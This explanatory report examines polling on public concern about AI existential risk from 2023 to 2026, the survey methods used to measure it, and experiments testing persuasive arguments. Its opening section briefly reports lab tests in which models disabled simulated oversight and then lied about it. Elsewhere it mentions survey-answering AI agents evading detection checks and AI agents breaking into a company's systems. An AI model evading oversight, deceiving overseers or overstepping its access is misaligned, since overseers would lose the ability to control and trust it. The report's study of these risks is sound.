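# How people with little interest in AI risk respond to arguments, demonstrations and warnings

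## What it means to be unconcerned, and how a change of mind is measured

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's power over its own future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, raised this worry decades ago. Most of the current debate is about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, uses that term for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

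For that to happen, AI systems would need the ability to get round human oversight, for instance by hiding what they do or carrying out long plans unaided. They would also need a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes, and people would have to give them access to things like energy grids or financial systems, where they could do damage. The tendency does not require malice, though newcomers often assume it does. It can arise because developers cannot fully predict what a system will learn from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The fear is that a system able to resist correction will make a similar mistake. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have already disabled simulated oversight and then produced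 false statements about having done so. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Six states that share a name

Calling a person "concerned" after they hear this case can mean several things. They may simply have heard of the risk. They may find it plausible, which researchers usually gauge by asking how probable they think such a catastrophe is (a risk estimate). They may worry about it in daily life. They may rank it high among important problems, especially when nobody has prompted them (pollsters call this salience). They may support a policy, such as creating a regulator or pausing development. They may also act, by writing to a legislator, giving money or changing jobs.

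Worrying about AI, thinking it likely to cause extinction and wanting it regulated don't guarantee one another, and they need not develop in a fixed order. Someone can want a regulator because of fraud, for example, and think talk of extinction is silly. Pollsters therefore ask about these attitudes separately. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults with separate questions about worry and the likelihood of extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% of the sample supported the standards without reporting the concern.

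Colin, an invented example, manages a garden centre. He heard on a podcast two years ago that AI might wipe out humanity, but he has never done anything about AI and has no plans to. When a pollster rings and asks how likely that outcome is, he says ten per cent, then never thinks of it again. If she had asked him to name the most important problems facing the country, he would have said rents and hospital waiting lists. He would also have agreed that the government should make AI companies test their products for safety, since agreeing requires nothing of him.

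Colin has heard of the risk, finds it plausible and supports a policy, but he is unconcerned in the sense that he does not worry about it, rank it high or act on it. He could accurately be described as either concerned or unconcerned, depending on the measure. His combination of views is realistic. In 2023 Rethink Priorities described earlier work in which the median American estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, though polling at the time showed much less public concern about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

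Nobody would board a plane with a ten per cent chance of crashing, so Colin's lack of concern may be inconsistent with his answer. But he may have said "ten per cent" only as a polite way of saying that he couldn't rule it out. People's answers depend partly on the options they are given. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI and shows that many people took a middle answer wherever one was available, and fewer then gave a positive view. Colin might also mean what he said, see nothing he could do about it, and put it out of his mind as most people do with their own deaths. One answer on the telephone can't show which explanation is right. It would help to ask him again a month later in a different format, and to ask what he would give up to halve the chance.

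### Four kinds of unconcerned person

Health psychologists met this problem earlier, when they studied why people skip precautions. Neil Weinstein's Precaution Adoption Process Model, first developed to explain why householders do or don't test for radon gas, sorts people's responses to a hazard into seven stages: unaware of it, aware but unengaged, undecided, decided against acting, decided to act, acting, and keeping it up. People can skip stages or return to earlier ones. The model's main claim is that people at the same stage share obstacles that differ from those at other stages, so one message for everybody will fail to address most of those obstacles.

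Marlow, Ferrer and colleagues (2018), in *Variation in health beliefs across different types of cervical screening non-participants*, applied the model to 839 British women. Of these, 254 had never heard of screening, 41 had heard of it but never thought about it, 118 had decided against it, and 426 meant to go but were overdue. The researchers measured how high the women judged their risk of cancer to be, how much at risk they felt and how much they worried. On a five-point scale of worry, the women who had never thought about screening averaged 1.29, against 1.95 for those who meant to go. The women who had never heard of screening averaged 1.84, which was not reliably different from those who meant to go, but they were more fatalistic and fewer of them had seen a doctor in the past year.

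For AI, a rougher division into four categories is enough. Someone unaware of the risk needs to hear the claim in a form they can follow, and there are no objections to address yet.

The unconvinced have heard the argument for AI risk and reject some step in it, perhaps that machines will become capable enough to be dangerous, or that nobody would notice and switch them off. A message has to address the step they reject. Some people who look unconvinced are instead ranking AI risk below other problems. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined Americans who, in 2023, disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most common reason they gave was that other problems mattered more. More evidence that extinction is possible would not address that objection.

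Colin is among the convinced but unworried. Raising his estimate of the risk from ten per cent to twenty might change nothing else about him. To worry him, a message would have to make the risk feel closer or more important relative to his other concerns, not just likelier. Campaigners care about this because elected officials respond to public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) bases its case for engaging the public on that premise.

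The last group is people who worry but do nothing. In the screening survey, about half of the women already intended to go. Marlow and colleagues point to research on bowel cancer screening in which perceived risk, worry and regret helped explain who intended to take part, while difficulties in people's lives better explained who followed through. Alarming such people further is a poor way to get them to act, and a definite task with a date would probably work better. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a person frightened of AI has no step as clear as making an overdue appointment, or as well supported by evidence. The survey also measured people only once, so it shows that the groups differ but not whether any message moves a person from one to another.

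### Ways of measuring a shift

In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask a question, deliver the message and ask again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a survey of this kind at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a short talk. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

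The median rose by twenty points, but the average rose by only about six. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The survey offered seven bands of probability, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next, and a few people changing bands were enough to move it. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of everything else that happened that evening, including answering the same question twice.

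A randomised experiment deals with much of this. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, researchers assign respondents to conditions by chance, and can then read differences between the groups' answers as effects of the conditions, plus some random noise. Suppose 500 people read an article about AI risk and another 500, the control group, read nothing. A week later, the share who worry has risen from 20% to 28% among the readers, but it has also risen from 20% to 25% in the control group, because an AI system broke into a hospital that week. A before-and-after survey of the readers alone would suggest that the article raised the share by eight percentage points. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of three points, and with groups of this size a gap of three points can easily come from luck.

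Researchers often give the control group a placebo, an irrelevant message of similar length, so that both groups spend about the same time concentrating on a text. Choosing a placebo can be difficult. In a study of AI risk, an article on beekeeping might serve, but one on self-driving cars would hardly be neutral. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. They had GPT-2, an early AI text generator, produce 5,000 different placebo texts so that no single choice could skew the result. Placebos are also useful in door-to-door experiments, because people who open the door to a stranger differ from people who don't. Having a conversation on an unrelated topic with the control group lets researchers compare only the people in each group who opened the door. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, in *The Design of Field Experiments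 With Survey Outcomes*, built a placebo into an experiment on door-to-door canvassing.

The easiest method, and the least trustworthy, is to show people something and then ask, "Did this make you more concerned?" *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) begins with a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct. When asked whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, 29% of Alabama voters said more likely. Hardly any of them can have meant it. They were using the question to say that they supported Moore anyway. Graham and Coppock describe this as reporting the level of an opinion instead of the change in it. When they let people state their level of support first, the exaggeration shrank substantially.

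The same thing would happen with a film about AI. Suppose 100 people watch it, 40 of whom were already worried. If 30 of those 40 tick "more concerned" just to say that they are worried, and 5 other viewers tick it because they actually became more worried, the film's makers can announce that it raised concern in 35% of its audience, when it did so in only 5%.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, and then for the opinion they would have held if they had not known the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports a test of this method with questions about a new COVID variant. When asked the usual way, 39% said that the variant had made them more concerned, compared with only 17% in the two-step version. Even the two-step version records what people believe about their own change of mind, and experiments show that these beliefs are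 sometimes wrong.

In a MaxDiff test, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. The results rank the messages against one another but do not measure how much any of them changes people's minds.

### Shifts that are not there

A demand effect occurs when people guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Suppose 100 people all put the risk from AI at 10% before a talk, and afterwards 20 of them write 30% to be agreeable. The average rises to 14%, though nobody's belief has changed. A control group doesn't necessarily remove this effect, because people who read about an unrelated topic, such as beekeeping, feel no pressure to give a particular answer about AI.

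Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, are not much of a concern in online experiments. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the study was meant to show. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answer did not change them consistently. One possible explanation is that many online respondents don't read closely enough to notice what the study is meant to show, in which case they may not be reading the message closely either. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence and also judged that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

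Those reassurances do not apply as readily to a lecture hall. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratory studies come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, whereas their own participants were alone at a screen. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour know which answer would please the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised their figures, and that anonymous polling reduces the problem without removing it.

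Self-selection can produce larger illusory effects. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 put the risk of extinction from AI at 50% and 900 put it at 5%, so the average is 9.5%. A talk on the subject attracts 60 of the worried and 20 of the rest. The audience's average is nearly 39% before the talk begins, so comparing the audience with the town afterwards will make the talk look very persuasive even if it changed nobody's mind. If the 20 sceptics leave early and skip the second survey, the average rises to 50%.

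Kestin and Soares matched each person's answers from before and after the event, which keeps people who left early from distorting the measured change. Matching doesn't make the audience representative of the town, however. Only one of the 89 matched participants had heard nothing about the subject beforehand, and those with little prior exposure arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's. The event is therefore weak evidence about how unconcerned people respond, however large the shift.

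Many online panels are opt-in, meaning that people sign themselves up, often for small rewards, and some click through at random. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, from March 2024, warns of errors especially among young and Hispanic adults. The Nation (2024) reported one such survey in which 12% of adults under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless respondents distort estimates of rare behaviour most. If 2% of people have contacted a politician about AI, and 100 careless respondents in a panel of 1,000 tick "yes" to everything, the survey will show nearly 12%. If the firm screens out the careless respondents one year and misses them the next, activism will seem to have grown sixfold. In a randomised experiment, careless respondents usually make a real effect look smaller, because they fall into both groups.

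A newer worry is that some survey respondents are AI agents. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that gave coherent, plausible survey answers and passed checks meant to catch it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a check in one survey is much easier than going undetected in a managed panel, where the firm tracks each member's identity, device and history over time. They add that nobody has shown contamination in such panels on a scale that matters. One of them works for Prolific, a panel firm, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still fair, so it is worth checking how a study recruited its respondents.

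### Concern and accuracy

Even a perfectly measured rise in concern would not show whether people's views had become more accurate. The Harvard audience's median answer rose from 50% to 70%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the question that Kestin and Soares adapted had a median answer of 5% and a mean of about 16%. If the researchers were roughly right, the event moved its audience further from the truth. But the researchers may well have been wrong, and nobody can check either group's answers yet. The researchers also answered more than two years earlier, and the Harvard audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which could push estimates up.

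After about an hour with one speaker, the audience also became more confident, and people with little prior exposure gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but one would equally expect it from an audience that had heard a fluent case and could not yet see what might be wrong with it. Of the ten self-described experts in the room, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

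There has been a similar debate about cancer screening, where for years the aim was to increase attendance. Marlow and colleagues describe a shift towards informed choice, in which people understand the risks and benefits before deciding, and a considered refusal counts as a decision. A communicator who took this approach to AI risk would test whether listeners could afterwards explain why some experts fear extinction and why others think it implausible. The communicator would not count it as a failure if some listeners ended up less worried.

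## How many people are unconcerned, and the reasons they give

By autumn 2026, only about a quarter of Americans told pollsters they were unconcerned about AI threatening human survival. But when a pollster asked which issues mattered most to their vote, about two-thirds did not include AI.

### Opinion from 2023 to autumn 2026

In April 2023, soon after some technology leaders called for a pause in AI research, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Nine per cent thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In answer to a separate question, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked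 below asteroids.

The polling firm YouGov provides the closest comparison with 2023. In April of that year, 44% of its respondents called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. In October 2025 it asked a similar question for Yahoo News, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The nine-point difference may partly reflect the change in wording. SmarterArticles also reports that in Pew Research Center's longer series on general attitudes to AI, the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the middle of 2026.

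In an early June 2026 poll by *The Argument*, an American magazine, 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is about half of YouGov's figure eight months earlier, which makes the rise look less steady.

More polls followed in September, after several people inside AI companies had publicly warned about extinction. The London firm Public First, polling for the news outlet Politico, asked how large a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said it was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The word "terrified" comes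 from the headline; respondents rated the size of the risk, not their own fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not concerned. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In a poll the same week by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

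| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, from SmarterArticles | October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
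| Politico and Public First, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | How large is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly |

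(The questions are paraphrases.)

It is hard to say how much of this was new in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, describes concern as rising quickly. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The view that AI is moving too fast was also widespread before the warnings. YouGov (2026) found that 71% agreed with it in a May poll for the *Economist*. That is higher than AP-NORC's figure four months later, but the two organisations recruit respondents differently, so the difference is not evidence that agreement fell.

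### The same person in different polls

In the table, the share of people who treat a catastrophe as likely, risky or worth concern ranges from 22% to 73%. Opinion has moved since 2023, but a good part of that spread probably comes from differences between the questions. Colin, the garden-centre manager, puts the chance of a catastrophe at ten per cent. He could easily tell Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate, since a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is hardly small, and tell Quinnipiac that he was somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do. But he would have to tell YouGov and The Argument that the outcome was unlikely. The same opinion would therefore put him among the concerned in only two of the four polls.

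The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people can interpret it as a question about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks extinction would be dreadful but almost certainly won't happen might reasonably tick "very concerned".

Small changes to the outcome a poll describes also affect the answers. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 41% were concerned while 45% were not. Six months later, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned and 25% not. Some people may have changed their minds in between, but Quinnipiac also named AI and asked about a potential threat, which is much easier to agree to than the end of the human race. Not everyone in the 73% was thinking of machines that escape control. When Quinnipiac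 asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Time limits lower the figures, which is why Rethink Priorities got 9% with a ten-year limit but 22% with a fifty-year one. YouGov set no limit and got 44%, though Rethink Priorities noted that some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of a very distant future.

The number of answers offered also affects the results. When Rethink Priorities allowed one choice for the likeliest cause of extinction, 8% chose a pandemic. When YouGov (2025) allowed up to three in August 2025, 26% did. The same thing happens with questions about what to do. Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety,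 while 47% wanted them to slow down.

The largest discrepancy of this kind is over whether AI will do more good than harm. Early in 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. About two months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm and 19% a balance. Its question offered finer gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of frightening machines. Rethink Priorities could not tell which of these differences, if either, affected the results.

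### Few people put AI first

The Argument's poll is unusually useful because the same people answered a question about extinction and one about priorities. While 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. The figures also imply that only about 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI, so most of those who listed it did not think extinction likely and were perhaps thinking of jobs.

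Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because someone whose third priority is AI would look the same in the data as someone who never thinks about it.

More people name AI when a poll lets them choose several issues. EconoTimes reports that AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026 about the most important issues in their vote, and 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five issues, but most people did not name AI. A Gallup poll that month found a similar order, with the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

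Even the 35% overstates how many people prioritise existential risk, because "artificial intelligence" on a list of issues also covers jobs, schools, electricity bills and local data centres. EconoTimes reports that 72% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and that 30% of registered voters polled by Gallup called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote.

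People rank AI low among important issues, but its importance to them is growing. The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk, surveyed five countries in June 2025 and found AI low on the list of important problems. Early in 2026, the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, though it had gained more importance over the past year than any other. AI ranks lower still when people aren't given a list. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, told a reporter (techyes, 2026) that AI and data centres weren't near the top when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds. Still, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats in Ipsos's polling wanted AI development to slow down.

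SmarterArticles offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It cites a March 2026 Gallup poll that asked Americans how much they worried about sixteen national problems, and it takes AI's absence from the list as a sign that people don't volunteer AI as a concern. But Gallup chose the list, so the absence doesn't show what respondents would have volunteered.

A minority of Americans are now "broadly unconcerned" if the term means saying no when a pollster asks whether they worry about AI threatening human survival. A large majority still are if it means leaving AI out of their top priorities. Many of the people who tell pollsters they are worried also leave AI out of their top priorities.

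Figures on everyday worry are harder to update. The finding that 72% worried little or not at all dates from April 2023, and it would be a mistake to quote it as current. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that it had not asked how much people worried about other things. If most people also worry little about nuclear war from day to day, the 72% is less remarkable than it looks.

Two more recent surveys asked how people feel about AI without mentioning extinction. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to tick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In Britain, King's College London (2026) found in April that 41% of 2,000 people aged 16 and over agreed that they were afraid of AI, and 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports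 that 27% of American workers worried about technology making their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

People may also see a risk as smaller when it is closer to their own lives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American.

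Few people have acted. The blog SmarterArticles cites a march of about 300 people in London on 28 February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The blog compares this with the September warnings and says that nothing happened in response. The turnout shows how small the active group was at the start of the year, but a march in February can't show how people responded to warnings in September.

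Support for AI policies is far wider than concern about AI risk. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI and found that respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

### A political gap

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in the United States were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals and stood at 44% among conservatives. If those figures are right, overall concern among conservatives barely changed during three years of news about AI.

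Other polls also show a partisan gap, but its size varies. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain". The gap is wider on questions about urgency. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and in YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Many Republicans therefore accept that AI might be catastrophic but do not treat it as urgent.

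President Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have contributed to the gap between the parties. If most of his dismissals came in September, they can't be the whole explanation, because the parties had already diverged by March, when YouGov found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned about a technology ending the human race. Conservatives may also find the people giving the warnings less convincing, as Engagious found when it cited the heads of AI companies. Gallup's October survey found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, so some of the gap may come from Democrats being more worried in general while the other party holds the presidency.

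Not every study finds a political divide. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological research, found no statistically significant relationship between political alignment and overall concern about AI, and its model explained only 8% of the variation in concern. However, the overall measure combined sixteen concerns, including discrimination and the suffering of AI systems, so a difference over extinction could disappear in the total. The University of Wisconsin–Madison also described AI as an unpolarised issue in October 2025. The parties still agree on one point, that the government should keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider this very or extremely important, with similar shares in both parties.

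### The reasons people give

The most detailed evidence on why people reject concern about AI risk still comes from a 2023 study by Rethink Priorities. That year the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had issued a statement that listed AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and asked whether they agreed and why. Two researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into one or more themes each.

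In 36% of the explanations, people said that other problems mattered more. Many named nuclear war or pandemics, which the statement had compared with AI, and many others named climate change. Some of them may have objected only to the comparison and would have supported action on AI. This theme was more common among the younger half of the sample (43%) than the older half (28%), even though younger people in the April 2023 poll were more likely to think AI could cause human extinction.

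In 23% of the explanations, people simply said that AI would not cause extinction, though some added that it might do other serious harm. Another 22% said that AI was not a threat *yet*, often as if that settled the matter. It would do so only if AI stayed harmless for a good while or people could respond in time once it became dangerous, and most respondents stated neither assumption. The "not yet" objection is the most likely to be out of date, since OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

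A less common reason, given by 9%, was that people would always control AI. Some thought that a machine can do only what somebody programs it to do, and others pointed out that chatbots already refuse to produce certain content. The same share mentioned AI's benefits, sometimes while accepting that it was dangerous. Five per cent said that AI lacked the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm. Only 3% dismissed the risk as science fiction. Two people out of 342 said that AI had no body.

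Rebutting each reason on this list may not change people's minds. Rethink Priorities warned that people often don't know why they believe what they believe, and that the reasons they write down may be rationalisations. Someone who says that AI is under control may be reacting to the sort of person who worries about it, and explaining how AI could escape control would then not persuade them. People can also have several reasons for the same view, so they may keep the view after rejecting one of them. The sample was young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and the percentages were not weighted to match the population.

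The study also analysed only the explanations of people who openly rejected the statement. In an earlier, representative survey, only 26% of Americans rejected it, while 59% agreed with it. Colin would probably have agreed, so the study does little to explain why someone like him can accept the risk and carry on as before.

Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, for the Associated Press. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He brought up *The Terminator* himself and said he didn't know where AI was going to end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. They also interviewed Kelly Opp, 62, from New Mexico, who worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections. The pace didn't bother her, because she thought technology always speeds up once it gets going.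 Theusch seems to feel helpless, while Opp sees AI as part of a familiar pattern. Neither reason is among the main themes from 2023, and two interviews can't show how common they are.

The April 2023 poll supports the idea that Theusch's priorities are typical. Rethink Priorities found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with everyday worry than expecting extinction was. It suggested that people can imagine losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and may think about it more because they could prepare for it. Another explanation it gave is that answers to a question about good and harm reflect every complaint a person has about AI.

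Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs also argue that people treat the danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives. They note that voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. That result fits their argument, but it concerns jobs, and nobody can experience extinction on a small scale first. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI a priority for most voters.

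Some people also doubt that those who warn about AI are sincere. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders talked about AI killing humanity as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful, while about half thought the leaders meant it.

Some people may also be more worried than they admit, for fear of sounding unhinged. To look for signs of this, Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. If people project their private views onto others, a few were understating their worry. They may equally have been bad at guessing what strangers think.

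## Whether written and spoken arguments change risk estimates

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, tested arguments for existential risk on the public, one at a time. The group's write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from one to five, and gave a second estimate.

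In the main round, 65% of respondents gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Initial estimates were fairly high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, and the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 15 would have come up about 7% of the time, so the poll offers only modest evidence that the arguments raised estimates.

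Some of the change in people's estimates was probably noise. People gave their estimates by typing in a text box, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range, and those who used the slider changed their estimates much more, both up and down. Someone who thinks the risk is roughly 10% could set the slider to 9% and later to 12% without having changed their mind. People who used the buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because two of the buttons, for under 1% and for 1–5%, made low answers seem reasonable.

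One of the eleven texts was a placebo. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it only discussed how AI might contribute to producing music. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising risk estimates, so two real arguments did worse than the placebo.

Some readers may have rated the music text as a good argument about music. Others may give any clearly written paragraph a middle score, since all eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3. Either way, campaigners who choose messages by asking people how compelling they are could easily choose the wrong ones. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their risk estimate from 26% to zero.

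### Which arguments did best

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments themselves, with some objections to each. The table groups them by how much they raised risk estimates in the poll.

| Result | Argument | Claim | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | AI could give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | The same is true of anything that gives people power |
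| Best | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | Developing such a technology need not lead anyone to use it |
| Best | Speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may also help people to take part faster |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not clearly dominated them |
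| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare | AI may not tend to have bad goals |
| Middle | Inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, so people will hand most decisions over to it | People already use software far better than themselves without losing power |
| Worst | Black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so they are likelier to go badly wrong | People have long used biological products they did not fully understand |
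| Worst | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts too |
| Worst | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off | AI might also reduce competition |
| Worst | Music (placebo) | AI may contribute substantially to music production | – |
| Last | Expert opinion | The experts best placed to judge often put the risk at between 0.4% and 5% | None of them has a record of forecasting such distant events |

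The ranking is weak evidence, because only about 45 people read each text. If 20% of them raise their estimates, the standard error (roughly, how far a sample's figure tends to fall from the true one) is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 45), or about 6 percentage points. An argument that raises the estimates of 20% of readers overall could easily do so for 14% of one sample and 26% of the next. Even if all eleven texts worked equally well, chance would typically put the best and worst about 19 points apart.

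The order may not be pure chance, though. The top three arguments all concern familiar human processes getting out of hand, and the next three concern dangerous new agents. If the order were random, those three would take the top places in only one of every 165 polls on average. But AI Impacts seems to have noticed the grouping only after seeing the results, and people can find some pattern in almost any list of eleven. The arguments AI Impacts considered worst also did roughly worst with the public, which is slightly better evidence that the order wasn't chance.

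A preference for arguments about people would also fit Quinnipiac's finding, two years later, that more Americans worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own. But those arguments may raise someone's risk estimate without convincing them that AI could escape human control. The earlier poll asked about extinction or disempowerment by any route, so its results would not show which route people had in mind.

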